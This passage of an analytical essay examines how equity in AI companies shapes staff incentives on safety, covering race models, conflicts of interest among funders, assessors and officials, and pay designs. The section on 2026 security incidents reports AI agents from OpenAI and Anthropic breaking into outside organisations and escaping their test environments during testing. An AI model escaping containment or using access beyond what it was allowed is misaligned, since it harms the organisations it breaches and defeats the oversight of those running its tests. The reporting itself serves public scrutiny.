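The calculations above assume that the owner still has all her shares when the disaster happens. But moving fast may raise the share price this year and cause the disaster three years later. If she sells a fraction s of her shares at the higher price before then, the risk-neutral limit of 16.7% is divided by 1 − s, so selling half doubles it to 33%. Once she has sold five sixths, she has recovered the original value of her whole holding, and a disaster that destroyed only the company could not leave her worse off than going slowly.

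The executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers cashed out much of their wealth by selling shares before their banks collapsed. Anthropic's lock-up delays such sales by little more than a year, but unvested shares keep an employee exposed to a fall in the share price for longer.

Selling early protects the owner only if buyers underestimate the danger. If they expected a disaster, they would pay less, and she would lose money immediately. But investors have little reason to discount the price for the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to profit from having foreseen it. Anthropic's registration statement also did little to draw their attention to this risk. Mowshowitz noted that it mentioned existential risk only briefly.

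### If a rival would cause the same disaster

Going slowly protects an employee's shares only if it makes the disaster less likely. Tan's model is an extreme version of the case where it doesn't. Two competitors, which could be companies or countries, race to release AGI, and the winner takes everything. With probability π the system is safe and worth V to the winner. Otherwise both competitors lose D. Releasing the system costs I.

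- The one that releases first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- The one that holds back expects −(1 − π)D.

The expected value of releasing first exceeds that of holding back by πV − I, so the harm from a disaster, D, doesn't affect the decision. Suppose V is 100, π is 50%, I is 10 and D is 200. Releasing first then has an expected value of −60, and holding back has one of −100. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the figures would be −960 and −1,000, so releasing would still be better by 40. Tan calls the range in which competitors release a system at an expected loss the "suicide region", and it widens as D rises.

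The result is stronger than in the race model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where companies can at least choose how much to spend on safety. It assumes that if one competitor holds back, the other will release an equally dangerous system. Tan contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where competitors choose before the race begins. There, both can hold back, and neither has a reason to start racing if the danger is greater than the advantage of being first.

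Reality probably lies between the two. Suppose the employee with $44 million, who values her life at $200 million, thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival will cause extinction even if her own company slows down. She will then accept a total risk of up to 8.3% if her company goes fast, compared with 3.5% if the rival posed no risk. That is 3.3 points more than the 5% she cannot avoid, so her reason not to add danger is almost as strong as before.

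She has a further reason to race if she believes the rival is more dangerous. Tan calls this the "saviour premium" and calculates it as D multiplied by the difference between the two chances of safety. The premium grows with a person's fear of the disaster, so the people most worried about extinction may be the keenest to race.

None of this applies to an accident that ruins only the employee's own company. A rival cannot cause such an accident and may even profit from it.

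### Accidents that everyone can see

The argument works well for accidents of that kind. By the earlier estimate, delaying a release by a month would cost an employee with $10 million in shares about $125,000. If the extra month of testing removed a 2% chance of an accident that would destroy the company, it would save her $200,000 on average. She should want the delay even if she cares only about money. A tester with the power to stop the release has the most reason to do so in this case, but that power also gives her the most to gain from approving it when the risk is small.

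Owning shares probably gives staff less reason to avoid catastrophe at Google DeepMind than at Anthropic, because an AI accident that would bankrupt Anthropic might cost Alphabet's shareholders only a small part of their money.

Trout's account of the nuclear industry shows how a shared stake can lead to better safety. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, American plant owners realised that they were "hostages of each other", since a failure at one plant turned the public against them all. They set up an institute to inspect plants and share good practice, and it became an unusually successful example of self-regulation. Trout stresses that the government's power to revoke licences backed the institute.

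Nuclear plant owners had a great deal to lose before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, but they organised only after it. People who fear for the value of their property also have a reason to hide accidents, not just to prevent them. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer and damaging facts began to emerge, other plant owners pressed the two to settle.

### The security incidents of 2026

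According to Semafor, the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 was one of at least five break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations (Chan (2026), *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Semafor described the Claude break-ins as less dramatic because a misunderstanding had in effect left Claude's test environment open. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September (Muncaster (2026), *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*).

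Staff who own shares have a financial reason to worry about accidents that become public, but the company often decides whether they do. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the first three organisations had not noticed the break-in. If outsiders detect only one accident in three and the company keeps quiet, an accident that would cut the share price by 30% if it became public costs owners 10% on average. Anthropic looked for its own incidents and published them three and a half months before its listing, which counts against the suspicion that equity leads staff to hide bad news. But OpenAI's disclosure had just made such breaches a public issue, and Anthropic would have looked far worse if its incidents had leaked.

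#### Effects on the companies' value

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how the incidents affected either company's value. Before July, private trades valued Anthropic at about $1 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware. The listing in November valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The incidents evidently did not ruin the company, though it might have been worth still more without them. The effect of the September disclosure is also hard to isolate, because Jacob Coxon resigned the same week and Amodei published his call for a slower pace a few days later.

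Disappointing sales had a clearer effect on Anthropic's valuation. Mowshowitz wrote that its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, which was slow by its own standards, and that prediction markets lowered their estimate of its value by about 4% on the news. That drop would cost an employee with $44 million in shares about $1.8 million. Mowshowitz blamed stronger competing models and customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept their data, among other things, but did not list the break-ins. If staff learn from the share price what investors care about, they would have learned from this episode to fear falling behind.

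Customers gave Anthropic some reason to invest in safety. In September, the company described its response to the incidents and introduced a system for businesses that monitors for misuse without storing their data (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). But the monitoring mainly guards against misuse by customers and would not by itself stop an agent from escaping during a test.

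Governments can hurt a company faster than customers can. Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026) records that in June the American government forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline within days of its release. Many AI shares fell later that month, but the law firm attributed this to worries about debt, spending and interest rates. The model was back online on 1 July, according to Lawfare, so investors had little time to learn what a long ban would cost.

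#### Whether the warnings changed behaviour

OpenAI's staff had both money and reputation at stake after the July attack, and the company upgraded its test security. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades were not good enough to prevent the escape that led to the second pause. A motive to prevent accidents is of limited use when staff don't yet know how to prevent them.

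Tan predicts that such "warning shots", disasters too small to threaten humanity, will not stop the race, because the winner would still take everything. The two pauses are evidence against the strongest form of that claim, since OpenAI gave up training time while its rivals carried on, though the second pause lasted only eleven days.

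## AI company shares held by safety funders, advisers and officials

If owning shares can lead a company's staff to take too much risk, outsiders have to catch the mistake. Charities fund research into the dangers, independent assessors test the models, and officials decide which rules apply and which products the government buys. Some of these outsiders also own shares in AI companies.

A person is financially disinterested in a decision if it cannot make her, her close family or the organisation that pays her richer or poorer. Hardly anyone fully meets this standard, because most pension funds own some technology stocks, so most rules tolerate small stakes and try to deal with large ones.

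Owning shares in an AI company does more damage when the owner's job is to check that company. Suppose a company's staff fail to recognise 30% of dangerous models, and an outside assessor also misses 30%. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% of dangerous models get past both. If the assessor owns the same shares and makes the same mistakes, 30% get through and her review adds nothing. Her review may even do harm, because the public trusts a model more once an outsider has approved it. An assessor who owns shares in a competitor is biased the other way, because she gains by finding fault.

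### Four ways to depend on a share price

These invented examples show what a 10% fall in an AI company's share price would cost.

| Connection to the company | Loss |
|---|---|
| She owns $1 million of its shares | $100,000 |
| She has $1 million in a fund that keeps 5% of its money in the company | $5,000 |
| Her husband owns $1 million of its shares | $100,000 for the household |
| Her charity gets half its $4 million budget from the company's staff, who give in proportion to their wealth | $200,000 for the charity, and perhaps somebody's job |

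A fund's manager usually has more at stake than an ordinary investor in it, because managers take part of the profit on other people's money. American conflict-of-interest law treats shares owned by an official's spouse as the official's own. A charity's dependence on its donors is the hardest of these interests to see, because a charity employee who owns no shares has nothing to list on a disclosure form.

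### Moskovitz, Tallinn and other funders

Two of the largest funders of AI safety work were among Anthropic's first investors. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, led the company's $124 million round in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested. Neither appears to have published how many shares he now holds.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, and he sits on its board (Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*). The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures (Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*).

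In 2025 Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle, according to Longterm Wiki, an AI-written reference site. If the vehicle still held the whole stake when Anthropic listed, it was worth $4 billion to $12 billion before dilution, depending on which of Anthropic's 2025 valuations the $500 million reflected. Moskovitz should no longer be able to keep that gain himself, but the causes he supports would still benefit from it. The sum is comparable to everything the couple have given through Good Ventures.

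Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many team members have close ties to organisations that benefit from its grants, and it covers personal and family gain. Such a policy can keep a staff member from approving a grant to her husband's charity, but it is much less effective for conflicts created by the main funder's own investments, because everyone who assesses AI grants there works for an organisation that depends on that funder's money.

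#### Investing in AI to pay for AI safety

Tallinn has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He gives three reasons. Well-known AI founders can easily raise money elsewhere, so his refusal to invest would hardly have slowed Anthropic. His giving grows with his wealth. His shares also gain the most when AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks safety work most needs funding.

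The third reason is that the shares serve as a kind of insurance. Tallinn accepts that he cannot spend shares he cannot sell, so the insurance works badly if very powerful AI arrives soon. Critics have also told him that an investment looks like an endorsement and makes it socially harder to criticise the company later. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans and feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said.

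Tallinn makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Several evaluators estimate how much good each extra dollar would do at each charity, and the fund combines their estimates. This involves more people in the judgement, but they are still advising an AI investor on how to spend his money.

His public record is evidence against the suspicion that he acts to protect the value of his shares. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and he signed the letter. His published funding priorities have included speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch. These measures would presumably lower the value of Anthropic's shares, although they would apply to its competitors too.

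In an earlier case, Tallinn gave money to a company he partly owned. Fortune (2020) reported that he donated cryptocurrency worth about $434,000 in 2018 and $316,000 in 2020 to Faculty AI, a London firm in which his investment company held just under 9%. Even if the donations had raised the firm's value by the full $750,000, his share of the increase would have been less than $68,000, so he can hardly have given the money for profit.

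Other funders want shares because they might bring influence. Omidyar Network, which funds work on responsible technology, asked Anthropic whether it wanted an investor who cared about its mission as well as returns. Omidyar was too late for that funding round but soon got another chance to buy, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*.

The largest holding of this kind belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. After the October 2025 reorganisation, it owned about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. The Foundation plans to fund work on making society more resilient to AI, among other causes, and nearly all its money for that work depends on OpenAI's value.

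#### Holden Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. In 2017, before Anthropic was founded, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed on its grant page that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy.

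Karnofsky left that board in 2021 and has since joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2025). There he led work on the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages dangerous capabilities. His wife's stake is worth $19.9 billion at the offer price. If he were an American official, the law would count that stake as his own. No equivalent law applies to charities or private companies.

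He has objected online to people who infer his opinion on a particular issue from his marriage, and says they have guessed wrong more than once. He did not deny that the conflict affects his views. These positions are compatible because a conflict of interest is a reason to be cautious about someone's judgement, but it doesn't let others predict what that judgement will be.

### Safety groups and the money from Anthropic's staff

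In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Semafor expected Coefficient and the OpenAI Foundation to be the main channels for this money. OpenAI has since postponed its listing, so some of the money may come later or not at all.

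Nobody appears to have published a forecast for AI safety groups alone, but even a small part of the total would greatly increase their funding. If 1% of the $76 billion in pledged and matched Anthropic shares went to AI safety over ten years, the field would receive $76 million a year. By comparison, Coefficient spent about $50 million on technical AI safety research in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki.

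Some groups have decided in advance what they will refuse. Transformer asked several of them about this, or looked up their policies, for its article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

| Group | What it does | Policy on AI company money |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests AI models | Refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions |
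| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Funds reporting on AI and publishes Transformer | Refuses money from frontier AI companies and currently from their employees |
| Epoch AI | Tracks AI progress | Accepts money from large AI companies |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI | Research and advocacy | No published policy on donations from the companies' employees |

METR told Transformer that it has generally been stricter than its rule requires. A group that bans direct gifts can still receive money from an Anthropic employee who donates to a pooled fund that supports it. Coefficient runs such funds for outside donors, and Longview Philanthropy offers something similar. To avoid these indirect gifts, a group would have to ask each fund where its money came from.

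Transformer has its own interest in the subject. It disclosed that Coefficient is its main funder and that Longview has donated to its publisher.

#### Criticism and replies

Critics worry that employee donations could shift the safety field toward a company's views even if donors never give orders. Suppose an Anthropic employee can donate to a group that tests models or one that campaigns to stop their development. She and most of her colleagues probably find the testing more sensible, so the testers can hire more people and the campaigners cannot. After a few years, the field agrees with Anthropic more than it used to, although no researcher has changed her mind. One critic on an online forum compared this to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs. Even if the drugs are good and the researchers are honest, the institute becomes less able to say that a drug does not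 work.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A refusal alone does not establish that motive, since funders turn down most applicants and may doubt that a campaign will work. The accusation would be stronger if Coefficient funded similar campaigns against other AI companies but not against Anthropic.

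Defenders reply that Anthropic's employees disagree among themselves, and some may well support its critics. Political donations offer some evidence of this. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, and its employees had given $401,250 to four candidates by March 2026, Transformer reported. But regulation of every company hurts Anthropic less than a campaign aimed at Anthropic, so these donations do not show that staff would fund such a campaign.

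The philosopher Leif Wenar criticizes the charitable movement that many of these donors belong to, but he wants them to spend money on making their own industry safer because they understand it. He also thinks it is risky for donors to pay the people who hold them accountable unless something holds the whole industry accountable. Coefficient has asked for more AI safety funders to correct its blind spots, but new donors will do little to correct them if they ask Coefficient where to give.

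### Rules for assessors and trustees

Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. The trustees who can elect most of its board are also supposed to have no financial interest in the company. These rules cover ownership, but donations are the more likely problem. According to Transformer, Karnofsky has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do these reviews.

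Suppose an assessor owns no shares but gets 40% of its budget from Anthropic's staff. It has no financial interest in the usual sense, but a harsh report could cost it more than a fall in Anthropic's share price would. A better rule would also limit how much of an assessor's income may come from shareholders in the company it reviews.

A company can also own part of an assessor. OpenAI's embedded assessors include Goodfire, a start-up that studies what happens inside AI models. Anthropic invested $1 million in Goodfire in 2025, according to press reports. The sum is tiny for Anthropic, and there is no sign that it has affected Goodfire's work. But a ban on assessors owning shares in OpenAI would not cover this kind of investment.

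### How governments handle officials' shares

American officials face stricter rules than funders do. A federal official commits a crime if she takes part in a decision that would directly and predictably affect her own finances or her spouse's. Governments have four main ways to avoid such a conflict.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal | The official keeps the shares and stays out of decisions that affect them | Someone else has to do part of her job |
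| Divestment | She sells the shares | She keeps any gain made before the sale |
| Waiver | The government lets her keep the shares and take part anyway | The conflict remains |
| Blind trust | An independent trustee manages her investments without telling her what they are | She knows what she put in |

Recusal often depends on the official's own judgement. In an agreement published by the Office of Government Ethics, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, promised to withdraw from certain matters if he decided that a reasonable person would question his impartiality. He also promised to consult an ethics official if a conflict arose.

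A blind trust works best for a broad portfolio that the trustee can quickly replace. It does little to reduce the conflict of interest of someone who puts in $10 million of one private company's shares, because she can guess that the trustee still holds them. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's AI safety taskforce as prime minister in 2023, kept his investments in a blind trust, which also kept the public from knowing whether they included AI companies. In 2025, after leaving office, he became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft and said he would give the pay to charity.

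Outsiders can check the financial disclosures of many American officials. Johnson, Roberts and Shaw (2026) published nearly 3,200 disclosure records covering more than 1,500 Trump appointees in *Documents Reveal a Web of Financial Ties*. The records are incomplete because at least a dozen officials declined to name former clients. No comparable database exists for the people who fund or assess AI companies.

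#### David Sacks's waivers

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's science council, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*. He served as a special government employee, a temporary role limited to 130 days of work a year. He sold his shares in Amazon, Meta and xAI, but he and his firm, Craft Ventures, kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI (Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025)).

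White House waivers let him work on policies that could affect the investments he kept. The law allows a waiver if an interest is "not so substantial" that it would probably affect the integrity of the official's work. In March 2025 the White House decided that his remaining stakes in private cryptocurrency companies met this test because they made up less than 3.8% of his investments, according to a letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that BitGo and Lightning Labs accounted for most of those stakes.

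Judging a stake by its share of someone's wealth favours the rich. For an official with $500,000 in investments, 3.8% is $19,000, but for one with $2 billion it is $76 million. The measure is partly reasonable, since a billionaire may care less about losing $1 million than a civil servant does, but few people would be indifferent to $76 million.

Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon in advance. Sacks answered on his podcast that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars of investments and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also said the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. However, the White House had the final decision on the cryptocurrency waiver, so the office could advise against it but not block it.

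In December 2025 Sacks helped shape an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Many of his investments could gain from lighter regulation, but he may have favoured it anyway. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist and an opponent of Sacks, told NPR that he worried more about Sacks's judgement than his conflicts of interest. If Bannon was right, it would have made little difference if Sacks had sold his shares.

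In September 2025 Elizabeth Warren's office (2025) published a letter asking Sacks how many days he had worked and whether he had passed the 130-day limit. Elon Musk held a government role while running xAI, and Blumenthal (2025) led a Senate inquiry into whether holding both positions could help xAI against its competitors and give it influence over its regulators. Blumenthal called xAI's first reply "blatantly, brazenly unresponsive".

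#### Emil Michael and xAI

Emil Michael, a former Uber executive, manages the Pentagon's dealings with AI companies. He owned part of xAI through an entity called KQ Partners while the Pentagon was buying from xAI. The dates below come from IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | He discloses an xAI stake worth $500,000 to $1 million |
| May 2025 | He takes office |
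| July 2025 | The Pentagon chooses xAI's Grok as one of four commercial AI tools |
| 18 December 2025 | The ethics office issues a certificate for the sale of his stake |
| 22 December 2025 | The Pentagon announces another agreement with xAI |
| 9 January 2026 | He sells the stake for $5 million to $25 million |

The certificate lets an official postpone tax on the gain by putting the money into assets such as government bonds. The filings give only ranges, so his gain could have been anywhere from $4 million to $24.5 million. The widely quoted figure of $24 million is close to the maximum.

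Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, said no decent ethics lawyer would let an official keep AI stock while he worked on AI. The Pentagon said Michael had complied with every ethics law. Whether Michael broke the law depends on whether he took part in the decisions about xAI, which is unclear from the public record. Requiring the sale soon after he took office would have made that question much less important and kept him from profiting from most of the rise in xAI's value during his first months in the job.

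Before the Defense Department's research and engineering chief was confirmed, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him about possible conflicts of interest involving technology companies that might seek defence contracts (*Warren Presses Defense Research & Engineering Nominee to Address Conflicts of Interest*, a release from her office).

Lazarus (2026) wrote that Michael then became the Pentagon's most aggressive public opponent of Anthropic in the dispute over military uses of AI. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026) reported that he had a multimillion-dollar stake in a direct competitor. If that competitor was xAI, he had sold the stake about seven weeks before the dispute came to a head, so he could no longer profit from it by hurting Anthropic. He remains influential. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t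 Cooperate* reported that in October he threatened AI companies with export controls if they did not cooperate with the government.

#### Purchases in office and a spouse's shares

Michael's stake dated from before he took office, but Army Undersecretary Michael Obadal bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock while in office, on the day the company listed (Levinthal, 2026, *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor*). SpaceX already owned xAI by then. It does billions of dollars of business with the Pentagon but has no contracts with the Army. US conflict-of-interest rules also generally allow officials to take part in decisions about a specific company if they own no more than $15,000 of its listed shares. A 10% fall would cost Obadal at most $1,500, so the purchase matters more for appearances than for his judgement.

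A watchdog also objected when the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, bought stock in three companies in spring 2026 (Raw Story, *Top Pentagon official's purchases flagged as 'clear conflict of interest'*, 2026).

Katie Miller, a podcaster, held as much as $1 million of xAI stock while she wrote posts criticising ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and praising Grok. She said nobody had paid her for the posts and that they reflected her own views, according to Free Press Journal's *Podcaster Katie Miller Vilified ChatGPT For Nine Months*. Her husband, Stephen Miller, is the White House deputy chief of staff (The Daily Beast, *Katie Miller’s Bombshell Million-Dollar Secret Exposed*). As a private citizen she may promote a company she partly owns. Her shares become a legal problem for her husband only if he takes part in a government decision that would directly affect them.

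#### Heads of the AI institutes

Ian Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI start-ups, including Anthropic, when the British government chose him in June 2023 to chair its AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built large general-purpose models or safety tools for them. He remained a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm.

The size of Hogarth's Anthropic stake is not public, but divestment can be very expensive. Press reports valued Anthropic at about $4 billion that spring. Someone who sold $100,000 of shares at that valuation gave up about $37 million by the November 2026 listing, before dilution. Hogarth could not have known this. The government got a chair who understood the technology and no longer gained when these companies' valuations rose.

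At the American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a director's past employer has mattered more than any documented shareholding. Collin Burns had been director for four days when he lost the job in April 2026, after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post. Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department that many people blamed his removal on the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, Mills reported, and an acting director took over.

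If the worry was that Burns might favour Anthropic, the government could have made him sell any shares and kept him out of decisions about the company for a year. With his removal, the institute also lost a researcher who knew how frontier models work.

### Whether strict rules would exclude the experts

People who have built frontier AI systems usually own shares in the companies that build them. If governments and safety groups barred these people from advising them, the remaining advisers would be independent, but they might offer little protection because they could not tell a real safety test from a staged one.

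The risk of losing qualified candidates is a good reason not to ban people who have owned AI stock, but a weak reason to let them keep it. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified to run an AI institute and 800 of them own AI stock. A ban on anyone who has ever owned it leaves at most 200 candidates. A rule that requires owners to sell leaves 600 if half of them would do so to get the job.

But under the lock-up, someone who left Anthropic for a government job in December 2026 might need about a year to sell all her shares. Until then she would have to recuse herself from decisions about Anthropic, and also about its competitors, since a delay to OpenAI's next model could raise the price of her shares. A specialist in biological weapons might still be able to do her job under those limits, but the head of an institute that tests frontier models could do very little of hers.

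Research on the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration helps show when a financial stake matters. In a 2014 study of 15 years of votes, Genevieve Pham-Kanter found that members with a financial tie only to the company whose drug was under review had about a 63% chance of voting in its favor, compared with 52% for the average member. Members who also had ties to the company's competitors showed no such bias. Peter Lurie and colleagues had earlier found that excluding members with conflicts would not have changed the result of any meeting they examined.

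A committee can include a few experts with declared shares in AI companies at fairly low risk, because the other members can outvote them. The risk is higher when one person decides, as the head of an institute often does, or when most of the committee owns the same stock. Experts who will not sell their shares could still explain the technology and answer questions, but leave the vote to people without shares.

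Officials who sell their shares may still hope for a future job at an AI company. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, soon after leaving the government. There is no evidence that she favoured the company while in office. But an official who hopes to work for an AI company and receive its shares has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and that reason will not appear in an ethics filing. A waiting period before such a move would weaken this incentive, but would also deter some experts from joining the government.

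## How pay could be designed to weaken the conflict

An AI company could avoid this conflict by paying the people who evaluate its models' risks in cash instead of shares. This is simpler than making them sell their shares, which a government can require an official to do before she judges an AI company. Adam Scholl proposed cash pay for risk evaluators in 2024, writing that nearly everyone responsible for sounding the alarm at an AI company risked losing huge sums by doing so.

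### Cash for evaluators

Ryan Greenblatt, the safety researcher whose messages later featured in OpenAI's dismissals, had made a similar proposal. The strongest objection he knew of was that colleagues have more reason to believe an evaluator who blocks a release if she owns shares, because she loses money by blocking it. They may also accept a costly decision more readily from someone they see as one of their own than from a member of a rival "AI safety" tribe.

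One reply was that a company should estimate the risk objectively and then do what it had decided in advance, and that if the outcome depends on how loyal the evaluator seems, its risk management is already broken. Greenblatt agreed but did not expect companies to reach that ideal, and he still favoured cash. He thought the case for equity would be good only if all the evaluators were incorruptible altruists.

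Whether to pay evaluators in equity or cash depends on whether warnings fail because evaluators don't give them or because companies ignore them. Suppose evaluators with equity report 60% of dangerous models and the company acts on 80% of their reports, so it stops 48% of dangerous models. If evaluators paid in cash reported 80% and the company acted on 70% of their reports, it would stop 56%. But if it acted on only half of their reports, it would stop 40%, and equity would be better.

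Another commenter thought replacing equity with cash would cost too much. Engineers and researchers at the large companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of 1,000 people would cost about $600 million a year. But few of those people evaluate risks, and doing the same for 50 evaluators would cost about $30 million a year.

Pay has risen since then. Anthropic's staff costs are more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year. If two thirds of that were equity, each person would receive at least $800,000 in equity a year. OpenAI's stock pay was higher, averaging $1.5 million per person in 2025.

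| Who gets cash instead of equity | At $600,000 each (2024) | At $800,000 each (Anthropic, 2026, rough estimate) | At $1.5 million each (OpenAI, 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 evaluators | $30 million | $40 million | $75 million |
| 1,000 staff | $600 million | $800 million | $1.5 billion |
| All 5,300 Anthropic staff | $3.2 billion | $4.2 billion | $8 billion |

Mowshowitz put Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. At that rate, the $75 million needed to pay evaluators in cash is about 0.1% of a year's revenue, which the company could easily afford. The $8 billion needed to pay everyone in cash is more than a year's adjusted operating profit and would be a serious burden.

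The harder problem is that evaluators paid in cash would miss out on growth in the share price. A grant of $1.5 million in Anthropic shares at the March 2025 valuation would have been worth about $27 million by the listing. An evaluator who took $1.5 million in cash would have ended up with far less than colleagues who took shares. If the company promised to make up the difference, her pay would depend on the share price again. It could instead pay a fixed premium. Doubling the $1.5 million for 50 evaluators would cost another $75 million a year.

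Evaluators who already own shares would also have to sell them. Buying out 50 people would cost $500 million at the estimated median holding of about $10 million, or $2.2 billion at the average of $44 million. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its listing and the accompanying private share sale.

Paying evaluators in cash would not make them neutral, because they would still depend on the company for their jobs. The hired agents in the earlier experiments favoured their clients even on a fixed fee. The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator, and people might be reluctant to move into a job that required giving up their equity. Above all, the executives who receive the evaluators' reports would still own shares.

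No frontier AI company appears to pay its own evaluators only in cash. The closest arrangement is to have outside assessors work inside the companies. METR, for example, refuses money from AI companies, so its staff can examine a model without their pay depending on the developer's share price.

### Equity that pays only if AI turns out well

Another commenter on Scholl's proposal suggested "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI was safely making the world much better. This would give staff a financial reason to prevent disasters that mainly harm outsiders, after which ordinary shares may keep most of their value.

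Suppose an employee has $10 million in shares, and a faster release would raise the share price by 20% but might cause a disaster that would then cut it by 30%. The table compares three kinds of pay for an employee who cares only about her average payout.

| What she holds | If the release goes well | If it causes a disaster | Highest risk of disaster she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | $12 million | $8.4 million | 56% |
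| Shares that pay nothing after a disaster | $12 million | $0 | 17% |
| A fixed $10 million that depends on there being no disaster | $10 million | $0 | 0% |

The condition removes much of the incentive to gamble, but she still gains from speed as long as the prize grows with the share price. A fixed prize removes that gain but may make her too cautious, since she would oppose even a tiny risk that was worth taking for everyone else's sake. Neither version does much more than ordinary shares to discourage risking extinction, because extinction would make those shares worthless too.

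Somebody would have to decide whether AI had turned out well, perhaps decades later, and people with billions of dollars at stake would lobby whoever made the decision. Staff might put little value on such a distant and uncertain payout, so a company would have to promise a much larger one to compete with ordinary shares. No AI company appears to have tried paying staff this way.

OpenAI tried a simpler limit, a cap on its old profit participation units. Weiss, in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, doubts that such caps work, because an owner with little more to gain becomes wary of financial risk in general and may oppose giving up value today for a safer product that pays off later. Some investors also want early access to the technology or want to sell to the start-up, and a cap on profits doesn't affect those interests. The second objection applies less to employees. A cap would probably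 reduce their interest in speed once their holdings came close to it.

### Selling earlier and more steadily

Letting staff sell their shares sooner reduces their financial stake in the share price without lowering their pay. Suppose an employee with $10 million in company shares moves $8 million into a broad fund that keeps 2% of its money in the company. A 10% fall in the company's shares would then cost her about $216,000 instead of $1 million. She would lose more if the whole AI industry fell, because such funds also own chip makers and other AI companies.

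Spreading out share sales also reduces how much an employee loses from a delay. If a postponed launch lowers the price by 10% for two months, someone who sells all $10 million of her shares during those months loses $1 million, while someone who sells an equal number each month for two years loses about $83,000. The preset trading plans that Anthropic considered before its listing could have this effect if they spread sales over a long enough period, and an employee who had committed to one could not hold back her shares to wait for a launch.

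Companies already allow some early share sales, mostly to attract and keep staff. These sales suit employees who might want to object or leave, but are less suitable for chief executives, because an executive who has cashed out has less to lose from a later disaster.

### Making it cheaper to leave

Giving staff longer to exercise their options after they leave helps those who can't afford to do so right away. In the earlier example, an engineer who resigned after four years lost $480,000 if she could raise the cash to exercise her options within 90 days, and $1.92 million if she couldn't. With ten years to exercise them, she could wait for a listing or tender offer and would lose only the $480,000.

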